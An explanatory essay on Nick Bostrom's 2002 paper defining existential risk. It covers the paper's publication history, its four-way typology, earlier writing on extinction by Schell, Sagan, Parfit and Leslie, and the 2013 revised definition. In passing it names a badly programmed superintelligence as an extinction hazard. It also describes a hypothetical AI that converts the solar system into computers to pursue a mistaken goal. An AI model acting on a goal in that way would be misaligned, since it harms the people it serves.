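# Bostrom's 2002 Definition and Typology of Existential Risks

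## The 2002 paper and the terms it uses

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any chance of developing much further. The paper sorts existential risks into four classes, roughly estimates their combined probability, and proposes what governments and individuals should do about them. It is about thirty pages long and covers nuclear war, engineered viruses, machine intelligence and hostile aliens, among other topics. Later writers have adopted, amended and criticized the definition, and much of the dispute concerns the word "potential".

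### Origin and publication

Bostrom wrote the paper early in his academic career. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists studies in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000, and a lectureship at Yale University from 2000 to 2002.

The paper began as a talk Bostrom gave in April 2001 to a special-interest group at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, California. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of machines that build things atom by atom, had founded the institute with Christine Peterson in 1986 to prepare the world for that technology (Bostrom 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom called the written text a "beefed-up" version of his talk, asked for comments, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. He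 added that it paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. That emphasis suited the audience, and the published text keeps it, listing deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways to go extinct, followed by nuclear war.

Bostrom had a first version ready within weeks and announced it in a message of 12 May 2001, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001). The abstract in that message differs a little from the published one. It refers to ruining the potential of "human civilization", while the published abstract refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which is broader because it could include successors who are not human. The final text also urges governments to spend a larger share of their defence budgets on counter-terrorism, civil defence and the monitoring of epidemics. A footnote explains that Bostrom wrote this before the attacks of 11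 September 2001, and that American priorities had since shifted in the direction he wanted, though not far enough.

The paper came out in March 2002 as volume 9 of the Journal of Evolution and Technology, an online periodical whose early volumes each consisted of a single article. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded it in 1998 as the Journal of Transhumanism. They also founded the World Transhumanist Association, which published the journal until 2004. Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to extend human abilities and lifespans beyond their biological limits. Its adherents want such enhancements to be safe and open to everyone. Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* credits the philosopher Max More with giving the word this modern, technological sense.

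Bostrom published his paper in a journal that he had helped to create and had once edited. That is a reason to look closely at its assumptions, but not evidence that it was reviewed leniently. Another philosopher, Mark Walker, was editor by 2001, and the University of Oxford's repository record for *Existential risks* marks the article as peer reviewed. The date of the journal's change of name is uncertain. *Journal History*, published by the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the periodical is now called, dates the change to November 2004, when a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took over. But a contents page of the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003) already carries that title above a 2003 copyright line, so the editors had probably adopted it earlier.

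The copy of the paper on Bostrom's website, where many readers will find it, differs slightly from the journal text. It gives his affiliation as Oxford, where he moved after Yale, and fixes misprints and dead links. It also corrects a footnote on the yield of the Hiroshima bomb from 2 kilotons of TNT to about 16. The web-page version replaces "Death" with a fatal car crash as the example in one cell of the opening diagram. The definition, the four classes, the probability estimate and the policy proposals are unchanged.

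### The course of the argument

Bostrom describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability, and he draws a grid of scope against intensity. Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if the harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk; a recession in one country is local and endurable; genocide is local and terminal; the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom marks the cell for global, terminal risks with an X and calls these risks existential.

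After defining existential risks, Bostrom explains why they need separate treatment. People have learned to handle fires, epidemics and wars through long, repeated experience, but an existential disaster allows no second attempt. Existential risks are also mostly new. He thinks there was probably no significant one before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the impact of a very large asteroid or comet.

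The longest part of the paper is a catalogue of hazards under four headings. Bangs are sudden extinctions, and the eleven listed include nuclear war, engineered pathogens, a badly programmed superintelligence, asteroid impact and runaway global warming. Crunches leave humanity alive but permanently unable to reach posthumanity, for instance because survivors of a collapse have no easily mined coal and oil left. Shrieks are outcomes in which posthumanity arrives in a narrow and impoverished form, as it might under a repressive world regime. Whimpers are outcomes in which a posthuman civilization gradually loses nearly everything of value, perhaps through evolutionary competition or alien conquest. Bostrom ordered the hazards roughly by likelihood, though he offered his ranking of the bangs only as a basis for discussion. Four of the twenty-three hazards, one under each heading, are entries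 for something unforeseen.

Bostrom then gives two ways to assess the probability of existential disaster. One is to estimate the chance of each disaster and subtract the total from one, which gives the chance of avoiding them all. The other is to reason from general features of the world, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. He concludes that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but describes this as a subjective opinion. In the policy section, he calls for more research, an international framework for sharing costs, readiness to use pre-emptive force as a last resort, and an effort to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. In an appendix, he explains in eleven numbered steps how competition among future beings might eliminate the activities that people now value. He presents this as a suggestive narrative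 and not a proof.

### Posthumanity and the technologies behind it

Bostrom explained little of the paper's vocabulary, which readers of the transhumanist journal that published it would mostly have known. Three of his four classes of existential risk refer to posthumanity, but he explains the term in a footnote. There he describes a society of technologically highly enhanced beings that people might one day be able to become, with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives than ours. A city whose residents lived in good health for a thousand years and learned advanced physics as easily as children now learn to read would be an example. Small improvements would not be enough. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom made fun of an earlier writer who had counted plastic surgery and frequent air travel among the signs that someone was on the way to becoming posthuman.

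The footnote cites the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom had drafted with contributions from other transhumanists. The standard for three kinds of existential disaster thus came from people who already thought posthumanity worth reaching. This does not make it a bad standard, but a reader who does not share that hope has no obvious reason to consider failure to reach posthumanity as catastrophic as extinction.

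The paper never defines superintelligence, but Bostrom uses the word to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. A machine that outdid the best physicists, negotiators, novelists and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can only play chess. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had already defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. This possibility matters throughout Bostrom's paper. Bostrom lists superintelligence as a hazard among both the bangs and the shrieks, but in the policy section he recommends getting it early because it could reduce other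 dangers.

An upload is a human mind that has been transferred from a brain to a computer. Bostrom describes three steps: scan a particular brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run a model of the whole network on a powerful computer. The resulting program can live in a robot body or a virtual world. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom assumes that a successful transfer preserves the person's consciousness, memories, skills and values. By 2005 he acknowledged that transhumanists disagree over whether the program would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. The danger he describes exists either way, because software can run faster and on more hardware than a brain can, so one upload might enhance itself far beyond everybody else.

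Molecular nanotechnology is the hypothetical construction of objects atom by atom. Coal and diamond are both carbon with the atoms arranged differently, so a machine that could place atoms at will could turn one into the other. Drexler's central device, the assembler, would use a detailed design, a supply of chemicals and a source of energy to build a wide range of structures with atomic precision. Bostrom worries about an assembler that copies itself. Robots the size of bacteria, feeding on soil and plants, could multiply until they had consumed the biosphere.

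People disagreed at the time about whether any of this was possible. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley maintained that non-biological assemblers cannot exist. In 2005 Bostrom replied that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he conceded that little nanotechnology funding at the time went to anything like Drexler's project. The lack of a published refutation is weak evidence that a technology nobody has built is feasible. Its feasibility matters a good deal for the 2002 paper because the hazard Bostrom ranked first depends on it.

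A singleton is a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. The present world is not one, because some two hundred states answer to no common authority. A world federation would be one if its decisions bound every member and none could leave. A singleton need not be dictatorial or uniform. Bostrom gives a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples, and he allows that many different groups and individuals could live under either. He needs the concept because he thinks that only a singleton may be able to hold off the evolutionary whimper described in the appendix, since any society that protected its less competitive members would lose ground to one that did not. Whether a singleton is a remedy or a hazard depends on who holds power and what they want, and elsewhere the paper lists a misguided world government as a cause of crunches and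 an intolerant one as a cause of shrieks.

### Probability and expected value

Bostrom uses "probability" in a subjective sense, to mean the best current estimate of how likely a disaster is, given what people know. If someone tosses a coin and covers it, the result is already settled, but anyone who has not looked should still estimate the chance of heads at one half. Bostrom's example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some of those involved feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people had to decide using the knowledge they had, which did not rule the disaster out.

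Because the paper uses "risk" in a subjective sense, a hazard can enter its list when experts are ignorant and leave it when they learn more, even if the hazard itself hasn't changed. The estimates are also hard to check. Bostrom remarks that betting odds could give subjective risk a practical measure in other contexts, but that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect.

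Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For two outcomes with values v₁ and v₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £1,000, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of £10. The same applies to losses, so a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth a million is as bad, by this measure, as a 25 per cent chance of losing something worth 40,000.

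Bostrom does not write out an expected-value calculation, but he relies on something like one. He argues that even if the chance of existential disaster were only about 1 per cent, the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. How much is at stake depends on whether one counts future generations and whether one discounts distant benefits, and he leaves the amount open. His own rule of action, which he calls Maxipok, is simpler than expected value. Under this rule, people should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. A dull but adequate future and a magnificent one count equally under Maxipok, whereas an expected-value calculation would give them different values.

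### Four positions on what makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom holds that a permanent loss of potential matters as well as extinction, even if intelligent life continues. The prevailing view before 2002 was that extinction is what matters, and that a disaster with survivors is a different and less serious kind of event. Others find the notion of potential vague and would instead ask how much of the future's expected value an event destroys. More thoroughgoing critics object that the whole standard rests on a contested ideal of what humanity ought to become. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes this objection political by tracing genocidal thinking to attempts to fix a permanent definition of the human.

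## The view before 2002: extinction as the catastrophe to avoid

Before 2002, most writers who worried about human extinction thought it was unlike any other disaster. The survivors of a terrible war or plague could have children and rebuild, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. Several writers developed this argument in the 1980s, mostly in response to nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, a separate group of technologists described future machines that might destroy or replace people. Bostrom cited the technologists at length but left out the best-known writers on nuclear extinction, although his case for taking the subject seriously resembles theirs.

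### Earlier ideas of human extinction

The idea that humanity could go extinct is fairly recent, and the historian Thomas Moynihan has traced how slowly it took hold. It conflicted with the principle of plenitude, an old doctrine that everything possible must exist, and most scholars before the eighteenth century doubted that any species could vanish. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species, and writers soon imagined human extinction. Byron described a lifeless Earth in his poem "Darkness" (1816), and Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows a man who outlives the rest of humanity after a worldwide plague.

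In their history of research on existential risk, Simon Beard and Émile Torres also find the field's main early sources in fiction. They start with an 1805 French novel by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, in which humanity faces an infertility crisis. H. G. Wells wrote two essays on extinction in the 1890s, and Isaac Asimov surveyed the possible disasters in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979).

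The atomic bomb made extinction a political question. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a bomb containing cobalt could make the planet unlivable, and in a Gallup poll that year 19 per cent of Americans said another world war would mean an end to mankind. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto gave a similar warning in 1955. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, by the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), opens with quotations from physicists who had helped build the bombs. The earliest is from Edward Teller, who wrote in 1947 that an atomic war with perfected weapons might "endanger the survival of man".

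### Schell and the second death

The journalist Jonathan Schell gave the fullest statement of the view in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). The New Yorker first published the book in three parts, and the peace movement took it up almost immediately. A reviewer in The New Republic later counted it and Schell's next book, *The Abolition*, among the few enduring books about nuclear weapons.

Schell feared that nuclear war could damage the conditions that keep people alive. He thought it exceedingly unlikely that the explosions and immediate fallout would kill everyone. Nuclear fireballs produce oxides of nitrogen, which destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and a thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light. This would harm crops, insects and the single-celled organisms on which ocean life depends. In one experiment, biologists found that with 16 per cent less ozone, an alga that dives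 for safety when the sun comes out would die on the way down. Each kind of damage could make the others worse, and nobody knew enough to calculate the total. Schell concluded that a full-scale war could cause extinction, but allowed that this might be unlikely.

Schell then argued that uncertainty about whether nuclear war would cause extinction should make no moral difference. Every earlier risk had been a risk within human life, and people who lost could try again, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. He compared the stake to infinity, remarking that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", and concluded that governments should act as though they knew that nuclear war would end the species.

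If every chance of extinction is an infinite loss, nobody has a reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance to an even chance. Bostrom avoids this problem by treating the probability as something to estimate and reduce. He considers a risk more serious, other things equal, if its probability is substantial and people can change it.

Schell argued, without relying on infinity, that extinction is a "second death", separate from the deaths of all the people alive at the time. He used two imaginary catastrophes to show the difference. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth and may one day restore the population. In the other, a chemical sterilizes everyone and does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but the species dies out. Someone who thinks the sterilization is a catastrophe must be counting a loss other than early death.

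Schell found it hard to say who suffers this loss. Unborn people have no names or individual features, and he asked what crime it would be to prevent them from existing, and against whom. He answered with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" rather than by adding up their lives. This world is made up of institutions, cities, art and science, and each person enters it at birth and leaves it at death. People can share in it only because others came before them and others will follow. Extinction would end that world, and so take something from the living as well as the unborn.

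Schell also thought the danger was permanent. He imagined a council with the power to abolish nuclear weapons destroying the warheads, the factories, the factories that built the factories, and the blueprints, but physicists could still work everything out again. Moving into space would not help, because the settlers would take their knowledge with them. He saw nuclear war as only one of countless threats that human power posed to the natural world, and he mentioned the greenhouse effect as another.

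In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Brian Martin agreed that Schell's case deserved close scrutiny because so many people had welcomed it, but found that Schell's scientific arguments for a significant chance of extinction did not stand up. If Martin is right, extinction can still be as bad as Schell thought, but nuclear war is a much weaker example of an extinction threat. This objection is less of a problem for Bostrom, who needs only the claim that nobody can be sure a nuclear war would spare the species. He adds that civilization might collapse even if some people survived.

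### Counting the people who would never live

Sagan used new evidence to defend Schell against those who had dismissed him as an alarmist. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities, together with dust, would block sunlight and cause a long period of severe cold, the "nuclear winter". Winds would carry the particles into the Southern Hemisphere within weeks. He put the threshold for nuclear winter very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic ones. Forty biologists who reviewed the findings said they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

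Some people had replied that this changed little. Earlier studies had put the dead at several hundred million, and killing everyone on Earth would be worse by only a factor of about ten. Sagan answered that such a count leaves out the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay the same size, that people would live for about 100 years on average, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he gave as typical for a successful species. That allows for 100,000 successive lifetimes. With roughly five billion people alive at any time, the total is

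100,000 × 5 billion = 500 trillion people.

Sagan concluded that extinction had stakes a million times greater than a war that killed hundreds of millions. His ratio fits a war with 500 million dead, since his estimate of 500 trillion future people divided by 500 million is one million.

The conclusion does not depend much on how long humanity would last. With only one million years left, the total would be 50 trillion people and the ratio would still be 100,000 to one. Discounting future lives matters far more. On Sagan's assumptions, about 50 million people are born each year. If a birth counts for 1 per cent less for each year it lies in the future, all future births together count for about 50 million ÷ 0.01, or five billion. The loss of those births is then only about ten times worse than the smaller war, though extinction also causes deaths directly. Economists discount future money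 because people could invest it and because they expect to be richer, but neither reason obviously applies to lives. Sagan didn't discount future lives, and he also listed culture, science and the efforts of past generations among the things that extinction would destroy.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that the bigger difference was between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

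Parfit's judgement would be wrong if only the number of deaths mattered. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the war that killed 99 per cent would kill around 4.75 billion, and the war that killed everyone would kill only 48 million more. His judgement makes sense if the 48 million survivors go on to rebuild. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and what people have done so far may be a small part of what they could do in that time. But if the survivors never recovered, the war that killed 99 per cent would also cost humanity most of its future, and the difference between the two wars would be smaller. Neither Schell nor Parfit ruled out such a case, but when they compared survival with extinction, they included recovery in survival.

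People can agree with Parfit about extinction without accepting his way of valuing outcomes. In 1989 the philosopher Robert Adams rejected Parfit's "impersonal" view, but held that people should be loyal to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, partly through their hopes for their children and grandchildren. His view is closer to Schell's common world than to Sagan's arithmetic. All these positions assume that human life is, on the whole, worth continuing. Bostrom acknowledges this assumption in his definition of a bang, where he writes that if it really were better not to exist, a collective decision to stop having children should not count as an existential disaster.

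### Leslie's book

In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, which covered far more than nuclear war. Bostrom called it excellent and cited it half a dozen times, including for figures on the world's plutonium and evidence on mass extinctions. He referred readers to its first two chapters for longer accounts of some of the hazards he listed, and to its fourth for the ethics of extinction.

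Leslie gave humanity a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries, which implies a risk of roughly 7 per cent per century if the danger is the same in each. The figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past extinctions, and it rests partly on the doomsday argument, a disputed statistical inference from the number of people who have lived so far. Leslie himself explained that the absence of earlier disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

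Leslie's 30 per cent chance of failure and Bostrom's figure of at least 25 per cent are estimates of different things, though the numbers are close. Leslie estimated the chance of extinction within a fixed period, while Bostrom set no date and included futures in which people survive.

### The technologists

Bostrom's other main source was a group of engineers, computer scientists and futurists, many of whom were enthusiastic about the technologies they warned against. Drexler was the most important of them for Bostrom's list of hazards. Bostrom cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) on the danger of robots that copy themselves and the difficulty of regulating nanotechnology, which needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. He also takes the idea of a defensive shield from the book. Later authors supplied other parts of the nanotechnology entries. Mark Gubrud, for example, argued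 in 2000 that two rivals with molecular nanotechnology would have strong reasons both to keep building weapons and to strike first.

On superintelligence, Bostrom cites the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on a coming technological "singularity", two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He also cites Moravec on the vast computing power that future civilizations may have, a premise of the argument that people might be living in a simulation. On machines with badly chosen goals, he refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001). Bostrom's example is a computer that turns the solar system into calculating equipment to solve a mathematical problem, because its makers mistakenly made a means into a final goal.

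Kevin Warwick had defended the idea, common in the press, that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war. Bostrom thought this extremely unlikely.

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, brought several of these dangers to a wide audience when Wired published it in April 2000. Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bostrom notes that the controversy over the essay drew attention to some of the hazards on his list. He also thanks Leslie, Gubrud and the economist Robin Hanson for comments, and Joy for discussions.

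The technologists feared other outcomes besides extinction. Hanson had written in 1998 that a race to colonize space might favour colonists who used everything they had to send out more colonists, until they had burnt up the resources that everyone shared. Some form of life would continue, but with little that people now value. Bostrom treats this scenario as related to his main example of a whimper. When discussing a crunch caused by a stable world government, he refers to Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*.

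### What Bostrom borrowed and what he added

Bostrom explains the names of his classes in a footnote. "Bang" and "whimper" come from the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang. All four names appear in the title of the philosopher John Earman's book about general relativity, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995). Bostrom gave the words new definitions unrelated to the physics.

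Lists of possible catastrophes were also familiar by 2002. Besides Leslie's book, Bostrom cites a 2000 magazine article, "20 Ways the World Could End", which briefly covers some of the same bangs. His innovation was to group extinction with futures that nobody would call extinction, such as a permanent halt to development or a posthuman world shaped by one person's wishes. Hanson and Huxley had described futures of this kind, and Schell and Parfit had explained why losing the future matters more than the number of deaths suggests. In Bostrom's definition, the common feature is the loss of the future, whether or not anyone is left alive. He then divides the category into four according to how the loss happens.

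Schell wanted a political settlement that would keep humanity safe from its own knowledge, and he thought survival could count as success even if people never went on to anything greater. For Bostrom, never developing an advanced technological civilization would be an existential disaster. A stable world that permanently gave up dangerous research might therefore satisfy Schell, but it could be what Bostrom calls a crunch.

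Bostrom's claim that existential risks cannot be managed by trial and error was partly new. Schell had already said that there would be no second chance, and Sagan had pointed out that nobody could test the long-term effects of nuclear war more than once. Bostrom extended the point from nuclear war to every hazard in his category. He also argued from economics that markets may provide too little safety from extinction, because it benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing towards it. Some hazards on his list may still leave room for learning from smaller accidents, since he admits that small asteroid impacts have taught people something about large ones.

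Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. The complaint was fairer about existential risk as a general category than about particular risks. He conceded that the literature on preventing nuclear war was vast, and scientists had been studying asteroid impacts for years. But few scholars had compared such dangers with one another, or with the less familiar ones that the technologists described.

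## Bostrom's view: permanent loss of potential counts alongside extinction

Bostrom counts a disaster that people survive as existential if it permanently ruins what they and their successors could have become. He set out this view in 2002 and revised it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in February 2013. The revision fixes several faults in the original wording, but it also makes clearer that the definition depends on a judgement about which futures are good.

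### Six categories of risk

The 2002 definition grew out of Bostrom's grid of scope against intensity, in which three levels of scope and two of intensity give six categories:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer, moderate global warming | Existential risks |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide, permanent enslavement |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death, permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime in prison |

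Bostrom uses "terminal" for both death and irreversible damage that takes away most of people's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". A life sentence is terminal in this sense, even if the prisoner lives for decades. Humankind could likewise go extinct, or survive but permanently lose most of its potential. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom measures a person's loss against the life that person hopes for, and humankind has no single hope. His definition of existential risk refers only to "potential".

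### The definition, term by term

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A war with survivors would not annihilate intelligent life, so under Bostrom's definition it could be existential only if it permanently and drastically curtailed that life's potential.

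"Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than *Homo sapiens*. It includes uploads, intelligent machines and any species that humans might evolve into. Émile Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, asked whether it would be an existential disaster if humans died out in a long volcanic winter but chimpanzees survived, since chimpanzees are intelligent too. Bostrom had already addressed this in a note to the 2013 article, where he takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates over time. Chimpanzees have shown no sign of being able to do all that, so human extinction would still be an existential disaster if they survived.

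The word "permanently" in Bostrom's definition separates existential disasters from ones that last a long time but end. Bostrom excludes a dark age, even a worldwide one, if it ends. Torres objected that a collapse lasting millions or even billions of years would not count, as long as people recovered afterwards. The 2013 article softens the requirement to harm affecting "all, or almost all, future generations", which would include a collapse that took up most of humanity's existence. A collapse of a few million years followed by full recovery might still be excluded.

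"Drastically" is a matter of degree, and Bostrom sets no threshold. Writers who define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value have tried to be more exact.

The vaguest word in the definition is "potential", which Bostrom never defines in the 2002 paper. His remarks about the end of the universe suggest that he measures potential by what physics and the available resources allow, not by what people expect or want at a particular time. If a civilization spread through space and eventually ran out of usable energy, he would not call its end an existential disaster, because by then it could have realized "a good part of its potential". Critics have asked whose ideal this measure of potential expresses.

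### Disasters inside and outside the category

In Bostrom's view, neither a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade nor a world war fought with conventional weapons would be an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that an endurable disaster can still be horrible, and that either of these could be terminal for a persecuted ethnic group. The exclusion depends on how long the harm would last, not how cruel it would be. A regime that was no more brutal but used surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible could be an existential disaster.

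Bostrom counts an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, because it was reasonably likely and its effects might have lasted long enough to be terminal. He says a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, is not an existential risk because it would not permanently destroy humankind's potential, though it might be terminal for the cities hit.

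These two judgements are hard to reconcile. Bostrom says an all-out war counts as long as nobody can be sure it would *not* exterminate humankind. By that standard, a war between India and Pakistan should also count unless people can be sure it would spare everyone else, and he gives no grounds for being sure. Excluding it because the chance is too small would require a minimum probability, which he does not give. It makes more sense to treat existential risk as a matter of degree and ask how likely each kind of war is to cause an existential disaster.

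### Subjective risk and the first atomic bomb

Bostrom calls the atomic test of July 1945 the first man-made existential risk because some feared it might ignite the atmosphere, even though it could not have done so. His standard is subjective, meaning that risk depends on what people know at the time. He later illustrated this with an empty cave, which is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion inside.

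Bostrom later described the relevant subjective probability as roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the available evidence. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. On Bostrom's account, von Neumann could be wrong about the risk even if nobody could ever measure it.

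It is unclear how large the risk of igniting the atmosphere was by the day of the test. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the bomb project, had ordered a study of the danger beforehand, and Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe such fears as "quickly dismissed". If the physicists had good reasons for dismissing them, the subjective probability was very small but not zero, because their calculations could have contained a mistake.

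Bostrom takes a general form of this point from a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis concludes that a disaster is very unlikely. The overall probability of the disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, for a total of about eleven in a million. Most of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would do little to reduce the total.

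The subjective standard also has awkward consequences for history. In a note, Bostrom allows that people in earlier centuries may have had some reason to fear that a comet or a plague would end the world. He adds that it was perhaps not even unreasonable to believe in a religious doomsday that prayer, sacrifice or the persecution of witches might avert. In 2013 he therefore called the atomic bomb only the first "clear-cut scientific" existential risk. People may be unable to tell that a danger is not real, and their precautions against it can do great harm.

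### What the 2013 definition changed

In the 2013 wording, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The main additions to the 2002 definition are "premature" and "desirable".

The definition includes the word "premature" because humanity cannot last forever. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe makes extinction inevitable, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. Bostrom made an exception for such an ending in 2002, but did not include it in his 2002 definition. He now counts extinction as premature if it happens before technological maturity, the stage at which productivity and control over nature come close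 to the feasible maximum. A civilization that reached this stage, used its opportunities well and died with the universe would be an "existential success".

Bostrom also changed his mind, or at least his terminology, about whether an existential disaster has to be bad. His 2002 definition of a bang made an exception for cases where it was better not to exist. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, while allowing that some might be fairly benign according to certain theories of value. One existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. The later usage has the advantage that people can agree that an extinction would be an existential catastrophe before they agree on how bad it would be.

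The word "desirable" makes explicit that great power and wealth are not enough to fulfill humanity's potential. Bostrom imagines machines that replace humans and build a rich, technologically advanced civilization but have no conscious experience. He counts this as a catastrophe because there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. He had already used "desirable" in 2002 to define shrieks, and the revision applies it to existential risk as a whole.

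Because the definition includes the permanent loss of potential, nobody can identify every existential catastrophe without making value judgements. Bostrom accepts this and compares the concept to democracy. A jar of pebbles is plainly not a democracy, but some borderline cases require a view about what a democracy ought to be. He also extends subjective risk to cover uncertainty about values. If a perfectly reliable genie offered to grant humanity any future it wished for, there would be no doubt about what would happen, but people might still choose a future that looked ideal and was in fact dismally flawed. Bostrom counts the danger of choosing badly as an existential risk.

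He also enlarged the grid, adding two longer-lasting levels of scope and a level of harm that people would barely notice:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
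| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Trans-generational risks affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational ones affect all or almost all future generations. The extra levels address a problem with the 2002 grid, where ageing seemed to belong in the existential cell because it threatens everyone and kills those it affects, even though the species survives it. Torres suspects that this is why Bostrom had already added a trans-generational level in 2008, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he edited with Milan Ćirković. "Crushing" replaced "terminal", which was a confusing label for harms that people can survive.

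Bostrom notes that both axes could be extended. Scope could include "cosmic" disasters, which would also destroy the capacity of the reachable universe to produce other intelligent beings, and severity could include "hellish" ones, which would leave people in a state much worse than death. He explores neither, so the existential cell includes both a painless extinction and a future of endless torment.

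### Good extinction and bad extinction

Torres tested definitions of existential risk against two imagined futures. The 2013 article predates Torres's essays, but parts of it can be used to answer both cases.

In the case Torres calls good extinction, natural selection turns humans into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species over millions of years. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but few would call this a catastrophe. The case is a problem for anyone who equates existential risk with the end of the human species, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did on its website. Torres agrees that it is not a problem for Bostrom's main definition. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth, because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth valuing. He adds that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself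 be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom still counts human extinction as a catastrophe even if another intelligent species could later evolve separately on Earth, because that species might never appear, or might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. But such a species would also be "Earth-originating", so it seems his definition should also require descent from humans, or at least continuity with them.

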